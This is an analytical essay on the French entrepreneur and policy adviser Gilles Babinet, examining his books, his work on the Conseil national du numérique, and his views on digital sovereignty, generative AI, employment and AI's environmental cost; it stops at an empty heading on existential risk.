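# Gilles Babinet on AI, digital policy and French society

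## Babinet's career and early optimism about digital technology, 2011 to 2017

Gilles Babinet (born in Paris in 1967) is a French entrepreneur and author who has advised governments on digital policy since 2011. He was the first president of the Conseil national du numérique (CNNum), which the French government set up that year to advise it on digital questions, and later returned as vice-president and then co-chair. In 2012 France also named him its Digital Champion, an EU role that involves promoting digital policy and advising the European Commission. He has written several books on how digital technology affects companies and the state, and has worked on reports for the Institut Montaigne, a French think tank.

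Babinet's subjects have followed the public debate, from the digital transformation of firms and schools, to the state and Europe's dependence on foreign technology, and more recently to generative AI and social networks. Up to 2017 he was optimistic about digital technology, and his one large worry was that France would be too slow.

### Companies and public offices

Babinet left school at 15 and passed the baccalauréat (the French school-leaving exam) as an independent candidate at 20. In 1989 he founded his first company, which did building work at height, and later a design agency. His best-known company is Musiwave, which he launched in 2000 to sell ringtones and music for mobile phones. The American firm Openwave bought it in 2006. Speakers Academy's *Digitale kenniseconomie*, an article from a Dutch speakers' agency, gives the price as 139 million dollars, but the press kit that the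 Conseil national du numérique (2021) issued when he became co-chair gives it as 139 million euros. Dollars seem more likely because the buyer was American. He also founded eYeka, where brands run creative contests among consumers, and Captain Dash, whose software showed marketing staff their company's own figures and outside data, such as weather and road traffic, on one dashboard.

Ministers probably came to him because he had built a mobile internet business and sold it abroad for a large sum, which was rare in France in 2011. Such successes stayed rare for years. A later Institut Montaigne report, whose summary is on Babinet's website, counts only three French start-ups worth more than a billion euros in 2017. He also appealed to governments of different parties. He got his first post under Nicolas Sarkozy, on the right, and Fleur Pellerin, a minister in the Socialist government that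 followed, named him Digital Champion. He returned to the CNNum under Emmanuel Macron.

A presidential decree created the Conseil national du numérique (CNNum), an advisory body, on 29 April 2011, and Babinet chaired it until 2012. The government could consult it on bills and draft regulations but did not have to follow its advice. *Nouvellement constitué, le collège du CNNum se réunit en plénière* (2018), a council press release, describes the terms on which he returned as vice-president that July. The prime minister appointed the council's thirty unpaid members for two years on the proposal of the minister for digital affairs. Ten came from digital business, ten from academia and ten from work on digital technology in society. Babinet, self-taught according to the council's later press kit, sat among the academics. He has also taught at Sciences Po, the Paris university best known for political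 science.

This dependence on ministers had already caused the council to collapse once. In December 2017, days after appointing new members, the government asked for the removal of one of them, the anti-racism campaigner Rokhaya Diallo. The president, Marie Ekeland, resigned along with 28 of the other 29 members, and the council had no members for months. During Babinet's vice-presidency, the council opposed the deputy Laetitia Avia's bill on online hate speech because it might harm civil liberties. Parliament passed the bill anyway, and the Constitutional Council struck out large parts of it in 2020.

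Babinet became co-chair of the CNNum in February 2021, with the banker Françoise Mercadal-Delasalles, and stayed until the government replaced the council. On 12 June 2025 Clara Chappaz, the minister for AI and digital affairs, announced a successor, now called the Conseil de l'intelligence artificielle et du numérique (CIANum). According to ActuIA's *The National Council for AI and Digital Technology Takes Over from CNNum*, its co-chairs were to be Anne Bouverot, the special envoy for the AI Action Summit, and Guillaume Poupard, a former head of the national cybersecurity agency. The new council's own *The AI and Digital Council* dates its decree to 4 September 2025 and the appointment of its members to 8 September. The decree amends the CNNum's 2017 decree, so the new council is legally a reworked version of the old one, and its role is still advisory. The many biographies that still list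 Babinet as co-chair are out of date.

He still did some public work. The government asked him to extend Café IA to the whole country, ActuIA reported. Café IA is a CNNum programme of informal local meetings where people discuss and learn about AI. According to the HEC Paris profile *Gilles Babinet*, he teaches undergraduates a course on machine learning and the environment, and is a member of the national committee on generative AI, which the government set up in 2023. He is probably no longer Digital Champion, since the CNNum's 2021 press kit listed the post among the mandates he had held and the HEC profile does not mention it. Neither source gives an end date.

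### Three books on the digital revolution

In his first book, *L'Ère numérique, un nouvel âge de l'humanité* (2014), Babinet argued that the digital era is a new age of humanity and that digital technology was upsetting five areas of life. The speaker profile *Gilles Babinet*, by Les Rencontres Économiques, a French economics conference, lists these as education, healthcare, the state, knowledge and production. Babinet made much the same case in the Dutch article, but with finance instead of production.

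Babinet argued that over twenty years knowledge had become available everywhere, often at almost no cost for each additional person. He gave the example of farmers in Mozambique, who use their mobile phones to get current weather information, tips on fighting parasites and advice on irrigation, and have larger harvests as a result. At the other extreme, he cited the analysis of millions of DNA strands or medical scans. In his view, neither would be possible without digitisation, networks and algorithms. He concluded that the countries that pull ahead will be those that can quickly get suitable knowledge to where it is needed.

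The farming example makes the mechanism easy to grasp, but it is weak evidence. The Speakers Academy article gives no figure for the rise in yields and cites no study, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from phones and how much from seed, roads or rain.

Babinet predicted that citizens would soon help to plan the places they live in, amend legal texts on a wiki and take over some of the work of public utilities, and he rejected the idea that this was decades away. In healthcare, he saw no sense in giving two people with the same illness the same treatment, now that doctors could fit it to a patient's history, DNA and surroundings. He expected care to become cheaper, easier to reach and more effective. This was well ahead of medical practice, since clinical trials support a standard treatment for many common illnesses. He noticed that people were afraid of the idea, but he said they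 had no reason to be and saw their fear as an obstacle to progress.

*Big Data, penser l'homme et le monde autrement* (2015) gave more attention to the drawbacks. The book explains what big data is and what people can do with it, and discusses the ethics of automation and machine learning, in which software learns patterns from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. *Gilles Babinet*, a short profile from the Zermatt Summit, a conference where he has spoken, mentions his interest in the ethical problems raised by third parties' growing use of personal data. His own medical example raises the same problems, because a doctor can fit a treatment to someone's DNA, history and surroundings only if somebody has collected all that information, and whoever holds it can use it for other purposes.

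Babinet's third book, *Transformation digitale* (2016), was about companies and what its subtitle calls the advent of platforms. Platforms are firms that, like an online marketplace or an app store, make money by connecting people who offer something with people who want it. Babinet argued that established companies and public institutions had only a vague idea of what was coming, and that many were wrong to expect a gradual adaptation because the rules themselves had changed. He attributed the change to flattening hierarchies, accelerating innovation in a connected world economy, and machines that had begun to learn. If he was right, a firm would have to change its structure to catch up, not just add a website or an app to its existing departments.

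The book draws on interviews with managers at international start-ups. The interviews are a reasonable way to learn how such companies work, but a poor way to learn whether those methods made them successful, since firms that organised themselves in the same way and went bankrupt are unlikely to be included. The claim that every sector faced the same upheaval therefore rests more on Babinet's judgement than on the interviews.

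### Policy reports and impatience with politicians

Alongside his books, Babinet worked on turning these ideas into policy. In 2013 he led an Institut Montaigne study, *Pour un New Deal numérique* ("For a digital New Deal"), which used figures and foreign examples to argue that digital technology was a major source of competitiveness. It identified three levers for the government: innovation financing, the modernisation of the state's own work, and the education and health sectors. The institute's 2015 report on big data and the internet of things (everyday objects with sensors and a network connection) argued that people still saw connected objects mainly as gadgets for wellbeing and leisure. It said France could become a leader in the field if it found the regulation that best allowed the sector to grow.

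About three years after the first report, the magazine Revue Politique asked him whether the state had improved. He said it had, but too slowly. In 2015 France had fallen two places to 16th of 28 countries in the European Commission's Digital Economy and Society Index. It had also dropped from 3rd to 10th in an international ranking of open data, the information that governments publish for anyone to reuse. He attributed most of that drop to the fees users still had to pay for a few basic datasets, including company records, maps and notaries' data. This is his most solid argument of the period, because he identified a measurable failure and a cause that a minister could remove.

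He blamed the politicians, who he told the magazine had stayed in the twentieth century. He said he sometimes spent the first third of a meeting explaining the vocabulary, whereas officials from Estonia or the Nordic countries went straight to serious questions, such as how to give citizens more power or how to build an open cloud without losing sovereignty. He called the way France organises power "neo-monarchical" and wanted to use digital tools to build consensus from below. His model was the online consultation that Axelle Lemaire, the junior minister for digital affairs, held on her "digital republic" bill. Nearly 20,000 people took part, and civil society mostly accepted the result. He said the only "idiocies" in the law were those that members of parliament put back in afterwards.

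Consultations of this kind can improve a bill. But 20,000 volunteers are a small, self-selected group in a country of some 66 million. They had a strong interest in digital law and, unlike the parliamentarians Babinet scolded, had not been elected. He largely assumed that more online participation would mean more agreement, and later admitted that he had misjudged the internet's effect on democracy.

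### What he told Parliament about AI in 2017

On 19 January 2017 Babinet spoke at a public hearing of the parliamentary office that assesses scientific and technological choices. De Ganay and Gillot, the deputy and senator in charge of the inquiry, printed the hearing in an annex to their report, *Pour une intelligence artificielle maîtrisée, utile et démystifiée* (2017). The annex is a good record of his views on AI before ChatGPT and the arguments that followed. He opened by saying that he had no deep expertise in the subject and followed it as an enthusiastic novice.

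His first point was about productivity growth, which he said was falling across the rich countries and had been under 1% in France for two years. AI could cope with very uncertain situations, he said, and so raise productivity in many fields, including document searches, legal research and passenger transport. He mentioned notaries' clerks and drivers as examples but did not discuss what would happen to them. In the debate afterwards, the robotics professor Fabien Moutarde said he thought fear of unemployment had held back automation in France, and that the jobs would disappear anyway if the country failed to automate.

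Most of Babinet's testimony was about how to organise research. China and the United States were now spending so much on AI that Europe could no longer compete on quantity, he argued; the Chinese company Baidu alone was said to spend a third as much on AI research as the whole of the United States. Europe would have to compete through a better model of science, and he found that model in open source, where anyone may read, reuse and improve a program's code. He set the École normale supérieure, a small and very selective Paris school with an outstanding record of Nobel prizes, against GitHub, a website where programmers share their work. GitHub had over 16 million coders and 37 million projects, he said, between 40,000 and 60,000 of them in AI. (He also spoke of 150 billion lines of code, a number that makes sense only for the whole site: divided among the AI projects alone, it would come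 to at least 2.5 million lines each.)

He concluded from this that the mathematics behind AI would remain mostly academic, but that anyone could write the code, and a self-taught person who had been programming since primary school could contribute a great deal. He said French research institutions understood none of this. As evidence, he cited his own experience of helping La Paillasse, an open biology laboratory in Paris, survive on small subsidies, and a 2016 OECD report that ranked France last for cooperation between companies and universities.

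Some people in the room had reason to disagree. Igor Carron, who ran a large machine learning meetup in Paris, pointed to scikit-learn, a free library of machine learning tools with about 200,000 users. Its developers worked mostly in France, partly with money from Inria, the national institute for computer science. Carron was complaining that nobody had mentioned the project all morning and that such projects struggled to survive, but his example also weakens the claim that institutions had no idea what open source was. Jean Ponce, who headed computer science at the École normale supérieure, said that his department and Inria met industrial funders every week, though he acknowledged that they were privileged.

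A deeper problem with the plan, which nobody raised with him, is that openness gives Europe no advantage of its own. GitHub was an American company, and an engineer at Baidu could download its projects as easily as a student in Lyon. Open source might let a country with less money keep up for a while, but it is unclear how that country would get ahead of rivals with the same code and far larger budgets.

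The only danger Babinet described to the parliamentarians was that France might slip into the second rank. He did not mention AI escaping human control, new laws to govern it, or who would own the systems the French would use. The entrepreneur Patrick Albert came close to the question of ownership in the debate. He observed that three of the speakers invited to discuss national strategy represented multinationals based in the United States, and said it was worrying that they were advising France.

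## Digital government and European dependence on foreign technology, from 2018

By 2020 one of Babinet's main subjects was who owned digital technology, a question he had passed over in 2017. He still wanted the state to use far more of this technology, but most of it came from American firms and some from Chinese ones, so following his advice quickly could make the state more dependent on them.

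### Supervising foreign suppliers

Babinet wrote *Être souverain en 2030* (Babinet and Lenoir, 2020) for a French journal of international relations with Théophile Lenoir, who ran the Institut Montaigne's digital programme. They thought states were losing sovereignty, the power to make rules by democratic vote and enforce them, in five areas: security, law, the economy, taxation and money. For example, police officers in the street cannot protect a company from hackers in another country, and some digital firms dominate a market in ways that the usual idea of a monopoly does not cover. They traced much of the loss to states' reliance on foreign systems to store essential data, draw maps and manage traffic, and even for some of their defence software.

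In their article, Babinet and Lenoir explored how the state could work alongside the companies instead of trying to restore its old monopoly on authority. It would accept that the companies understood their own systems better, and make them use that knowledge for public ends. For example, French law forbids discrimination, but a company that makes software for choosing between job applicants is best placed to test whether the program discriminates. The state would therefore specify the test, check that the company had carried it out properly, and punish it if it had not. Officials would need to be able to tell a good test from a bad one, so they called for more expertise among politicians and civil servants, and for outside audits like those in accounting and finance.

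Their harder case was 5G equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. One line among millions in the code might copy everything on the network to a server in China, they wrote, and China might even shut the network down remotely. But if the state insisted on trusted suppliers, it could delay the network and hold back the economy. They pointed to the European Commission's compromise, under which operators assess the risk of each supplier, avoid depending heavily on any one of them, and keep risky equipment away from sites such as ministries.

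An audit might find the line of code that copies the data, but it cannot stop a foreign government from ordering a supplier to cut off its customers. Buying from several suppliers reduces that risk only if they are not all subject to the same government. Babinet and Lenoir raised the possibility of a remote shutdown only in the case of China.

### The Health Data Hub

The Health Data Hub, a French public platform that gives researchers access to health data, originally stored the data with Microsoft. The data protection authority, the CNIL, and France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, both warned that American authorities might obtain the data. Babinet disagreed with them at a hearing on 6 May 2021, recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *Bâtir et promouvoir une souveraineté numérique nationale et européenne* (2021). He spoke for himself, since the CNNum had not yet taken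 a position. He said that the state should weigh the risk against the benefit, and that everyone should be able to use the tools of the "hyperscalers", the few companies with the largest data centres. He accepted that someone might use the data for intelligence purposes and that France had to deal with this.

Weighing the two is sensible, since slower medical research also harms patients. But it favours Microsoft only if Microsoft's service delivers the benefit. The Assemblée nationale's inquiry report *Les dépendances structurelles et les vulnérabilités systémiques dans le secteur du numérique* (2026) describes the arrangement as a failure on every count, from data protection to performance. The platform has since left Microsoft.

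Babinet treated the health platform as a short-term question. For the long term, he wanted a strong policy on industry, cybersecurity, microprocessors and education. He also called for a European defence body that would be independent of NATO and have a large cyber component. He wanted research funding modelled on DARPA, the American defence agency that paid for the forerunner of the internet.

The chair, the deputy Philippe Latombe, asked Babinet to define sovereignty, a word that Latombe suspected people of using as a slogan. Babinet replied that it could come only from a political project and now depended on technology. Babinet's co-chair, Françoise Mercadal-Delasalles, defined it more practically, as the limit beyond which an organisation does not hand its vital parts to others. She added that the organisation should spread those parts among several suppliers and understand its systems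 well enough to build them itself later.

### Reorganising the state

Babinet always thought the state had to do more than buy technology. He called his 2020 book *Refondre les politiques publiques avec le numérique* ("Recasting public policy with digital technology"). In 2021 he told the deputies how much he disliked the word *dématérialisation*, the usual French term for moving public services online, because it suggests that the state need only copy its old procedures onto a screen. He gave the example of schools, which had gone online during the pandemic without rethinking how they taught.

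In an interview from 5 June 2025, published in *Le service public à l’épreuve de l’intelligence artificielle* (Agnoux, Theuret et al., 2025), Babinet first discussed civil servants who use generative AI without telling anyone and may leak data as they do so. Three government inspectorates, IGF, IGAS and IGA (2026), support his point about covert use, citing a study in which 40% of local authority staff used AI tools covertly. They also found that each administration was experimenting on its own, with little coordination or sharing.

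Babinet proposed a chief technology officer who would report to the prime minister and meet him once a month. However, France already has a central digital directorate, the Dinum, partly under the prime minister's authority. Ministries had to get its approval for any digital project above 9 million euros, a threshold the government raised to 15 million in March 2026. The Assemblée nationale inquiry found that they often got round the rule. In a quarter of the 25 procedures in 2024 and 2025, the ministry asked for approval so late that the Dinum could not give an opinion. The labour ministry continued with a system for managing employment subsidies after two unfavourable opinions, the second of which should have suspended the project. By the third review, the ministry had spent 72% of the project's investment budget.

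These cases support Babinet's complaint that the French state works in silos. They also suggest that a new officer would achieve little alone, because the Dinum's approval was already formally required. Someone has to be willing to stop a minister's project. A monthly meeting with the prime minister might help, but only if the prime minister was willing to argue with ministers.

Babinet's call for more in-house expertise has better evidence. In 2024 the government opened 345 posts to bring digital work back from contractors, but it did not keep up the effort. The Dinum estimates that these posts saved a net 18.3 million euros in 2025. Babinet blamed the state's recruitment difficulties more on its management culture than on pay, but the head of the security forces' digital agency told the inquiry that a new pay scale had been a major step forward.

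His position on software had hardened since 2021. He now wanted the state to move its budgets from proprietary programs to open source, adopt a sovereign cloud (storage and computing outside foreign control), and ban certain tools, "like those of Microsoft". He did not explain the change, though Donald Trump's return to office probably contributed to it. Open source is a better answer here than it was to the research race he had discussed in 2017, because a ministry with its own copy of a program can keep using it whatever a foreign government decides. The inquiry recommends that other services follow the example of the French gendarmerie, which has moved to open source.

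The choice is less obvious with AI models. Jacques Priol, a former local government manager who contributed to the same collection as Babinet, asked whether a town has more control over a French model trained on unknown data than over an American one trained on open data. He also reported that only 21 of 250 local AI projects in a study had gone into regular use, so much of what Babinet expected AI to do for public services was still at the trial stage.

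Babinet also worried that citizens would not trust a more automated state. He mentioned Parcoursup, the platform that allocates university places, which people distrusted even though it used no AI. He wanted volunteers independent of the state to help develop and correct such systems. But volunteers cannot correct a system if the administration tells them almost nothing about it. Soizic Pénicaud, who studies public algorithms and also wrote for Agnoux and colleagues, reported that in an inventory of 72 systems in national institutions, only three had a published budget.

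### Why Europe has few large technology firms

On 4 June 2025, the day before the interview, Babinet explained to the foreign affairs committee of the Assemblée nationale why Europe had produced so few alternatives to American software. The minutes, *Compte rendu Commission des affaires étrangères* (2025), still list him as France's Digital Champion, so he may have kept that post longer than his other profiles suggest.

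He said the internet develops in phases, such as online shopping, smartphones, social networks and AI, and that newcomers have their best chance when a phase begins. He thought that moment had passed for existing kinds of social network. He cited Qwant, the French search engine meant to rival Google, as an example of how hard it was to make up a twenty-year delay. But he expected AI to produce new kinds of social network, with TikTok as a possible forerunner, and thought European firms might find a place there.

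Qwant is a fair example, but it was never a full test of whether Europe could build a search engine, because for years it took many of its results from Microsoft's Bing. TikTok fits the second half of his argument well. It spread worldwide when Facebook and YouTube already had billions of users, because it offered something different and had a rich Chinese parent company.

Babinet thought Europe lacked two things, the first of which was capital. He said that around a thousand American venture capital funds, which buy stakes in young companies, had closed in 2024, and that funds large enough to finance a company like OpenAI were replacing them. Investments had grown from tens of millions of dollars to tens of billions. He therefore wanted a single European capital market and funded pensions. French pensions are mostly pay-as-you-go, meaning that workers' contributions pay for current pensions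 and leave little to invest. In a funded system, each generation's contributions are invested, and some of the money can go to start-ups.

This would create a large pool of savings, but it would be slow and expensive, because workers would have to save for themselves while still paying for people who have already retired. The money would not necessarily stay in Europe either. Dutch pension funds, which have been very large for decades, invest heavily in the United States.

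Europe also lacked a single market, in his view. Doctolib, a French company that lets patients book medical appointments online, had to start again in Germany and then in every other country, he said, whereas an American start-up had 320 million consumers under one set of rules. He claimed that Al Gore had introduced a ban in 1993 on American states legislating on the internet.

No such ban exists. In 2018 California passed a broad data privacy law and a law on net neutrality (equal treatment of internet traffic). About twenty states now have general privacy laws, and Texas makes pornographic websites check the age of their visitors. Federal law does restrict the states in some ways, as it has protected websites from most liability for what their users post since 1996 and barred new state taxes on internet access since 1998. Babinet may have had these federal laws in mind. But two weeks before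 he spoke, the House of Representatives had voted for a clause to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, which would have been pointless if states had no such power. The Senate later removed the clause. Babinet also overstated the contrast with Europe, since the EU's main law on personal data applies directly in all 27 member countries.

His wider point holds despite the mistake. The Assemblée nationale inquiry also lists a unified market, along with venture capital, among the three sources of money for American technology firms. Doctolib's difficulties, however, come more from health insurance and medical rules than from internet law, and an American health company also faces different rules for doctors in each state.

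The third source on the inquiry's list is government contracts, which Babinet left out of his answer. The inquiry estimates that French public administrations spend 1.5 billion euros a year on software from outside Europe, and that they could already replace 1 billion euros' worth of it. That money is available much sooner than money from a new pension system would be. But the rules on public contracts do not allow a buyer to prefer a supplier because it is French, or even European.

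### Bigot and Chikirou on who owns the platforms

Two deputies at the June 2025 hearing thought Babinet was focusing on the wrong problem. Guillaume Bigot, of Marine Le Pen's Rassemblement national, said that American platforms could take away a French creator's income overnight by changing their terms of use, leaving the creator no recourse. He wanted France to worry less about regulation and build its own platforms for the hundreds of millions of people who speak French. He gave the video site Dailymotion as an example and blamed Brussels for the state's weakness.

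Babinet replied with the argument about phases, saying that the time for such networks had passed. Vincent Champain, another speaker, added that nobody wants to chat in a "state café", though he thought a group of European media companies might try. Dailymotion's history does little to support Bigot's position. The site started in 2005, at about the same time as YouTube, and in 2013 the French government blocked the sale of a majority stake to Yahoo. Dailymotion stayed French, but most of the audience went to YouTube.

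The stronger objection came from Sophia Chikirou of the left-wing La France insoumise, who told the speakers that they had avoided the real subject, the ownership of the means of producing and distributing content and of storing data. She asked why France kept health and local government data on American-owned servers when the United States applied its own law to them. Babinet pointed to the EU's talks on a security certificate for cloud services. He said he personally thought this would change nothing about the platforms, because where data is stored has no effect on the algorithms, and concluded that he therefore did not see the problem.

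This is true of social networks. Facebook could move its French users' data to Lyon and still rank their posts exactly as before. Champain supported him by arguing that Americans own most of these companies, yet the United States still has most of the same problems. But Chikirou had also asked about hospitals and town halls, for which the important questions are who can read the data and who can cut off the service. Babinet seems to have known this, since the next day he called the choice of a sovereign cloud a major issue of sovereignty.

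A larger capital market would not settle her question either. It would help founders grow their companies, but they could still sell them to buyers outside Europe. The inquiry devotes a section to foreign groups that buy French technology companies, and Babinet himself had sold Musiwave to an American firm.

### The loss of access to American models in June 2026

On 12 June 2026 Anthropic, an American AI company, suspended access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for non-Americans, without notice, after a US government order that cited national security. Access returned on 1 July. While the suspension was still in force, the Conseil de l'IA et du numérique (CIANum), the successor to Babinet's council, responded with *Dependance Day* (2026). CIANum's members thought a large and lasting cut-off of ordinary services, such as office software or cloud hosting, unlikely, but noted that Nicolas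 Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court under American sanctions, had already lost access to American digital services.

According to the Conseil de l'IA et du numérique, keeping data and computing power on French soil might help in negotiations with Washington but would not be enough to prevent a cut-off. Babinet was therefore right in his argument with Chikirou that location alone makes little difference, but she was right that ownership matters, because an American company has to obey its government wherever its servers are.

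Latombe, who questioned Babinet in 2021 and chaired the 2026 inquiry, wrote in his foreword that France had not really made progress in those five years. The inquiry's detailed findings are slightly more encouraging. Ministries mostly use French suppliers for their specialised applications and store most of their data themselves. They depend on foreign suppliers mainly for general software from three American companies, Microsoft, Oracle and VMware, and the government could, with patience, find substitutes for much of it.

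Advanced AI models are much harder to replace. The CIANum wants public buyers to favour European products, and it wants European countries to reserve part of their computing power for research on the most advanced models. France has few places where developers can do such work, and the council names only Mistral and AMI Labs. It also warns that the data centres under construction in France will not make the country more independent if American companies use most of their capacity.

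## Generative AI, its regulation and its risks, from 2023

In 2017 Babinet's only worry about AI was that France would fall behind. By 2024 he was also talking about lost jobs, regulation and whether to halt the technology's development. In between, OpenAI had released ChatGPT, the best-known example of generative AI, which produces text, images or computer code on request. At a hearing in March 2024, recorded in the Ville de Paris' *Auditions d'acteurs du secteur de l'intelligence artificielle (IA)* (2024), he compared its arrival to that of the Ford car. The combustion engine dated from 1859, he said, but its effects became visible only around 1908, when ordinary people could get a car.

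### The Commission de l'intelligence artificielle

In September 2023 the government asked fifteen experts how to put France at the forefront of AI. The economist Philippe Aghion and Anne Bouverot chaired the group, the Commission de l'intelligence artificielle (French Artificial Intelligence Commission). Babinet was a member, along with Yann LeCun (then Meta's chief AI scientist), Arthur Mensch (the head of Mistral) and the trade unionist Franca Salis-Madinier. They delivered their report, titled *AI* (2024) in English, the following March. In it they made 25 recommendations and called for 5 billion euros of public money a year for five years.

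The members gave the text general approval as a "majority consensus", so Babinet did not necessarily agree with every sentence. A week after the report came out, he told Paris councillors which parts mattered most to him. The CNNum had pushed for the first recommendation, a nationwide public debate on AI, and he had fought for funded pensions as a source of investment, while colleagues worried that people would call them "nasty liberals". The report's summary is more cautiously worded and mentions only redirecting savings towards innovation.

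The commission estimated, by comparison with earlier technologies, that AI would add 250 to 420 billion euros to France's annual GDP after ten years. Annual productivity growth would rise by 1.3 percentage points if AI had the same effect as electricity in Europe in the 1920s, and by 0.8 points if its effect was closer to that of the American computing boom of the late 1990s. Over ten years these increases add up to about 14% and 8%, which in an economy of some 3 trillion euros gives roughly the commission's range. The commission expected the boost to end once all companies had adopted AI, unless AI also sped up invention, an effect it thought impossible to quantify.

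The arithmetic is correct, but the forecast's accuracy depends on whether AI is comparable to electricity and computers. The economist Daron Acemoglu instead estimated how many tasks AI could profitably take over, and in 2024 put the US productivity gain at less than 1% over ten years. His estimate now looks too low, because AI can do many more kinds of work than it could then.

The commission expected AI's overall effect on employment to be favourable. It thought AI could directly replace only 5% of French jobs, because the other 95% include tasks that AI cannot perform. It also found that companies adopting AI tended to take on staff. Neither argument is very strong. If AI does half the work of ten translators, five may be enough, even though no translator's job has been fully automated. And a company that adopts AI may grow by taking customers from a competitor, which then lays people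 off.

The commission gave little space to catastrophic risk. It wrote that existing systems would not end humanity, and that an existential threat was hypothetical and might never arise. It still wanted France to be able to test the most advanced models, and proposed a World AI Organization that would set binding standards.

Critics published a counter-report accusing the commission of neglecting AI's dangers. This is partly unfair, since the commission listed biosecurity, cyberterrorism and "critical emergent behavior" among the risks and made an ambitious proposal for a world body with binding powers. But its reassurance was mostly about the systems of 2024. In a later chapter, it predicted that machines would overtake people in more and more areas, and said this could weaken democracy, displace workers and concentrate wealth and power in a few hands. It did not include people losing control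 of the machines among these dangers. It offered reassurance mainly by saying the change would be gradual, but people could still lose control during a gradual change.

Citing a RAND study, the commission wrote that generative AI did not seem to make biological weapons any easier to produce than an online search did. This assessment was soon out of date. By the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI had both added special safeguards to new models because they could no longer rule out that the models would give a novice serious help in making such weapons.

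### Productivity, jobs and inequality

Babinet has made larger claims than the commission. At the Assemblée nationale in June 2025, he called AI the greatest upheaval our civilisation has ever faced, for good and ill. He said that even if the technology stopped developing, it would eventually bring unprecedented productivity. He thought society was completely unprepared for the consequences, which he expected to affect work, social life, information and even private life.

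Babinet presumably meant that the increase in productivity would be unprecedented, since productivity itself reaches a new record in most normal years. That would be a very bold forecast. French output per hour grew by about 5% a year in the 1950s and 1960s, and even the commission's optimistic scenario would leave growth far below that rate. Babinet gave the deputies no figures, so it is hard to tell how far he disagreed with the commission.

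In Paris the year before, he had been more specific about jobs. He said that translators and graphic designers in the United States were already losing work, as were the less qualified people who draft legal opinions. He wanted more training and an observatory to find out which companies were introducing AI well and which badly. This was a clear advance on 2017, when he had not discussed what automation would mean for workers.

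The councillors pressed Babinet on how AI would affect the city's own staff. Émile Meunier, a Green, accepted that software might check building applications and leave officials more time to negotiate with developers. But he expected the first budget cut to eliminate those officials' jobs, so that the public would gain nothing. Babinet answered that public services existed first to serve the public and only second to provide employment. He doubted that the total number of public jobs would fall, because adapting to climate change would require so much work, but he opposed keeping people in a department with little to do. He preferred the Scandinavian system of "flexicurity", in which people lose jobs more easily but get support and training until they find another.

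Marek Kurek, who sat on a council of European residents of Paris, objected that a job gives a person independence, whereas someone who lives on public money depends entirely on the state. Flexicurity partly answers this objection, since its support is meant to be temporary. But it works only if people can find another job, and Babinet did not explain what would happen if AI reduced demand in several occupations at once.

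French evidence from 2026 supports some of his concern, though the effects are still limited. Adjerad and Vermersch (2026), at the national statistics office INSEE, found signs that employment had turned down over the previous two years in the activities most exposed to AI, particularly computer programming. Value added in those activities was rising, in France as in the United States, whereas a simple shortage of customers would normally have reduced output too. This does not prove that AI was the cause, since technology companies had also overhired during the pandemic. The Direction générale du Trésor (2026), the French Treasury, still judged AI's effect on total employment to be relatively small. The two findings are compatible because programmers are a small part of the workforce.

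Adjerad and Vermersch also found that the adjustment seemed to affect mainly young people entering the profession. Babinet had not mentioned programmers in Paris, and in 2017 he had described self-taught coders as one of France's best hopes. The finding also raises a problem for his remedy, flexicurity. It protects people between jobs, but a graduate who cannot find a first job usually has no right to unemployment benefit in France.

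Babinet told the Paris councillors that people think digital technology makes a small elite very rich without spreading its benefits, and that twenty years of experience had proved them right. He hoped AI would develop differently if enough people understood it and took part in shaping it. He also thought that, with pension funds, everyone would know their own money was financing the digital economy. But a pension fund pays out according to what each person has put in, so a cleaner would get much less from an AI boom than a manager, and understanding AI would not increase her share.

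### *Green IA* and the environmental cost of AI

In *Green IA* (2024), a book on AI and the climate, Babinet argued that AI can reduce emissions because it can weigh many factors at low cost. Much pollution comes from decisions that people make using simple rules because working out the best answer each time would take too long. For example, a farmer may spread fertiliser evenly over a field even though the soil varies.

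A Google test in aviation shows how large the savings could be. The commission cited this example, which is not from Babinet's book. Aircraft leave contrails, white lines of ice crystals, when their exhaust meets cold, humid air. Some disappear within minutes, but others spread into thin clouds that trap heat. Whether this happens depends on temperature, humidity, altitude and the time of day, so a pilot cannot easily predict it. Google trained a model on weather data and satellite images to forecast where lasting contrails would form, and American Airlines pilots used the forecasts to fly slightly higher or lower on 70 flights.

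The test flights produced 54% fewer contrails. Contrails account for about 35% of aviation's warming effect (the commission wrongly calls this a share of emissions "by volume"). If every airline achieved the same result, aviation's warming effect would fall by 54% of 35%, or about 19%. The test flights burned 2% more fuel, but only some flights need to change altitude, so Google estimated the extra fuel for a whole airline at about 0.3%, which barely changes the total. A bigger concern is that the result of 70 flights may not hold in crowded airspace, where aircraft cannot change altitude freely.

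Such savings have to be weighed against the electricity that AI consumes. The commission cited an estimate that AI would use 85 to 134 terawatt-hours in 2027, about as much as Argentina or Sweden uses in a year. Generating that much electricity would release about 40 to 60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide at the world's average emissions per unit of electricity. Aircraft release more than 900 million tonnes a year, and cutting their warming effect by 19% would be equivalent to avoiding at least 170 million tonnes.

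On these figures AI comes out well ahead, but the electricity estimate dates from 2023 and is probably much too low. The International Energy Agency put the consumption of all data centres at about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024 and expected it to more than double by 2030, largely because of AI. The comparison is also a little misleading, because forecasting contrails takes only a tiny part of this electricity and most goes to other uses, including chatbots and image generators. Airlines could avoid contrails whether or not people used chatbots, so the savings from avoiding them do little to justify AI's other electricity use.

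There is also the rebound effect, in which people consume more of something because a saving has made it cheaper. The commission unintentionally gave a good example when it noted that a Google search with AI used ten times as much energy as an ordinary one, and found it hard to imagine Google offering this to its 5 billion users. Two months later Google began placing AI summaries above its search results in the United States, and by mid-2025 they reached more than 2 billion people a month. Producing billions of answers had become practical because engineers had made each one much cheaper.

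Contrail avoidance does not have this problem because it saves the airline no money. For the same reason, few airlines will do it unless a government makes them. This fits Babinet's argument in *La France doit miser sur l'IA au service de l'écologie* (2024), a column for the business newspaper Les Echos, that environmental services can exist only where innovators and regulators work closely together. He thought American green technology funds had disappointed investors in the 2000s partly because the federal government could not get the states to adopt common standards. Cheap shale gas and Chinese solar panels probably hurt these funds at least as much.

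The column was mainly about business. Babinet thought France had almost no chance of producing a leader in general AI services and should specialise in environmental uses of AI. France already had large international companies in water, waste and electricity, such as Veolia, Suez, EDF and Schneider. This is more convincing than his 2017 plan to compete through open source, because open-source software is also available to rivals, while Veolia's customers and its experience of running water networks are not. But he gave no figures for emissions, and his list of French strengths in electricity includes Total, which earns most of its money from oil and gas.

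### Existential risk and the idea of a moratorium

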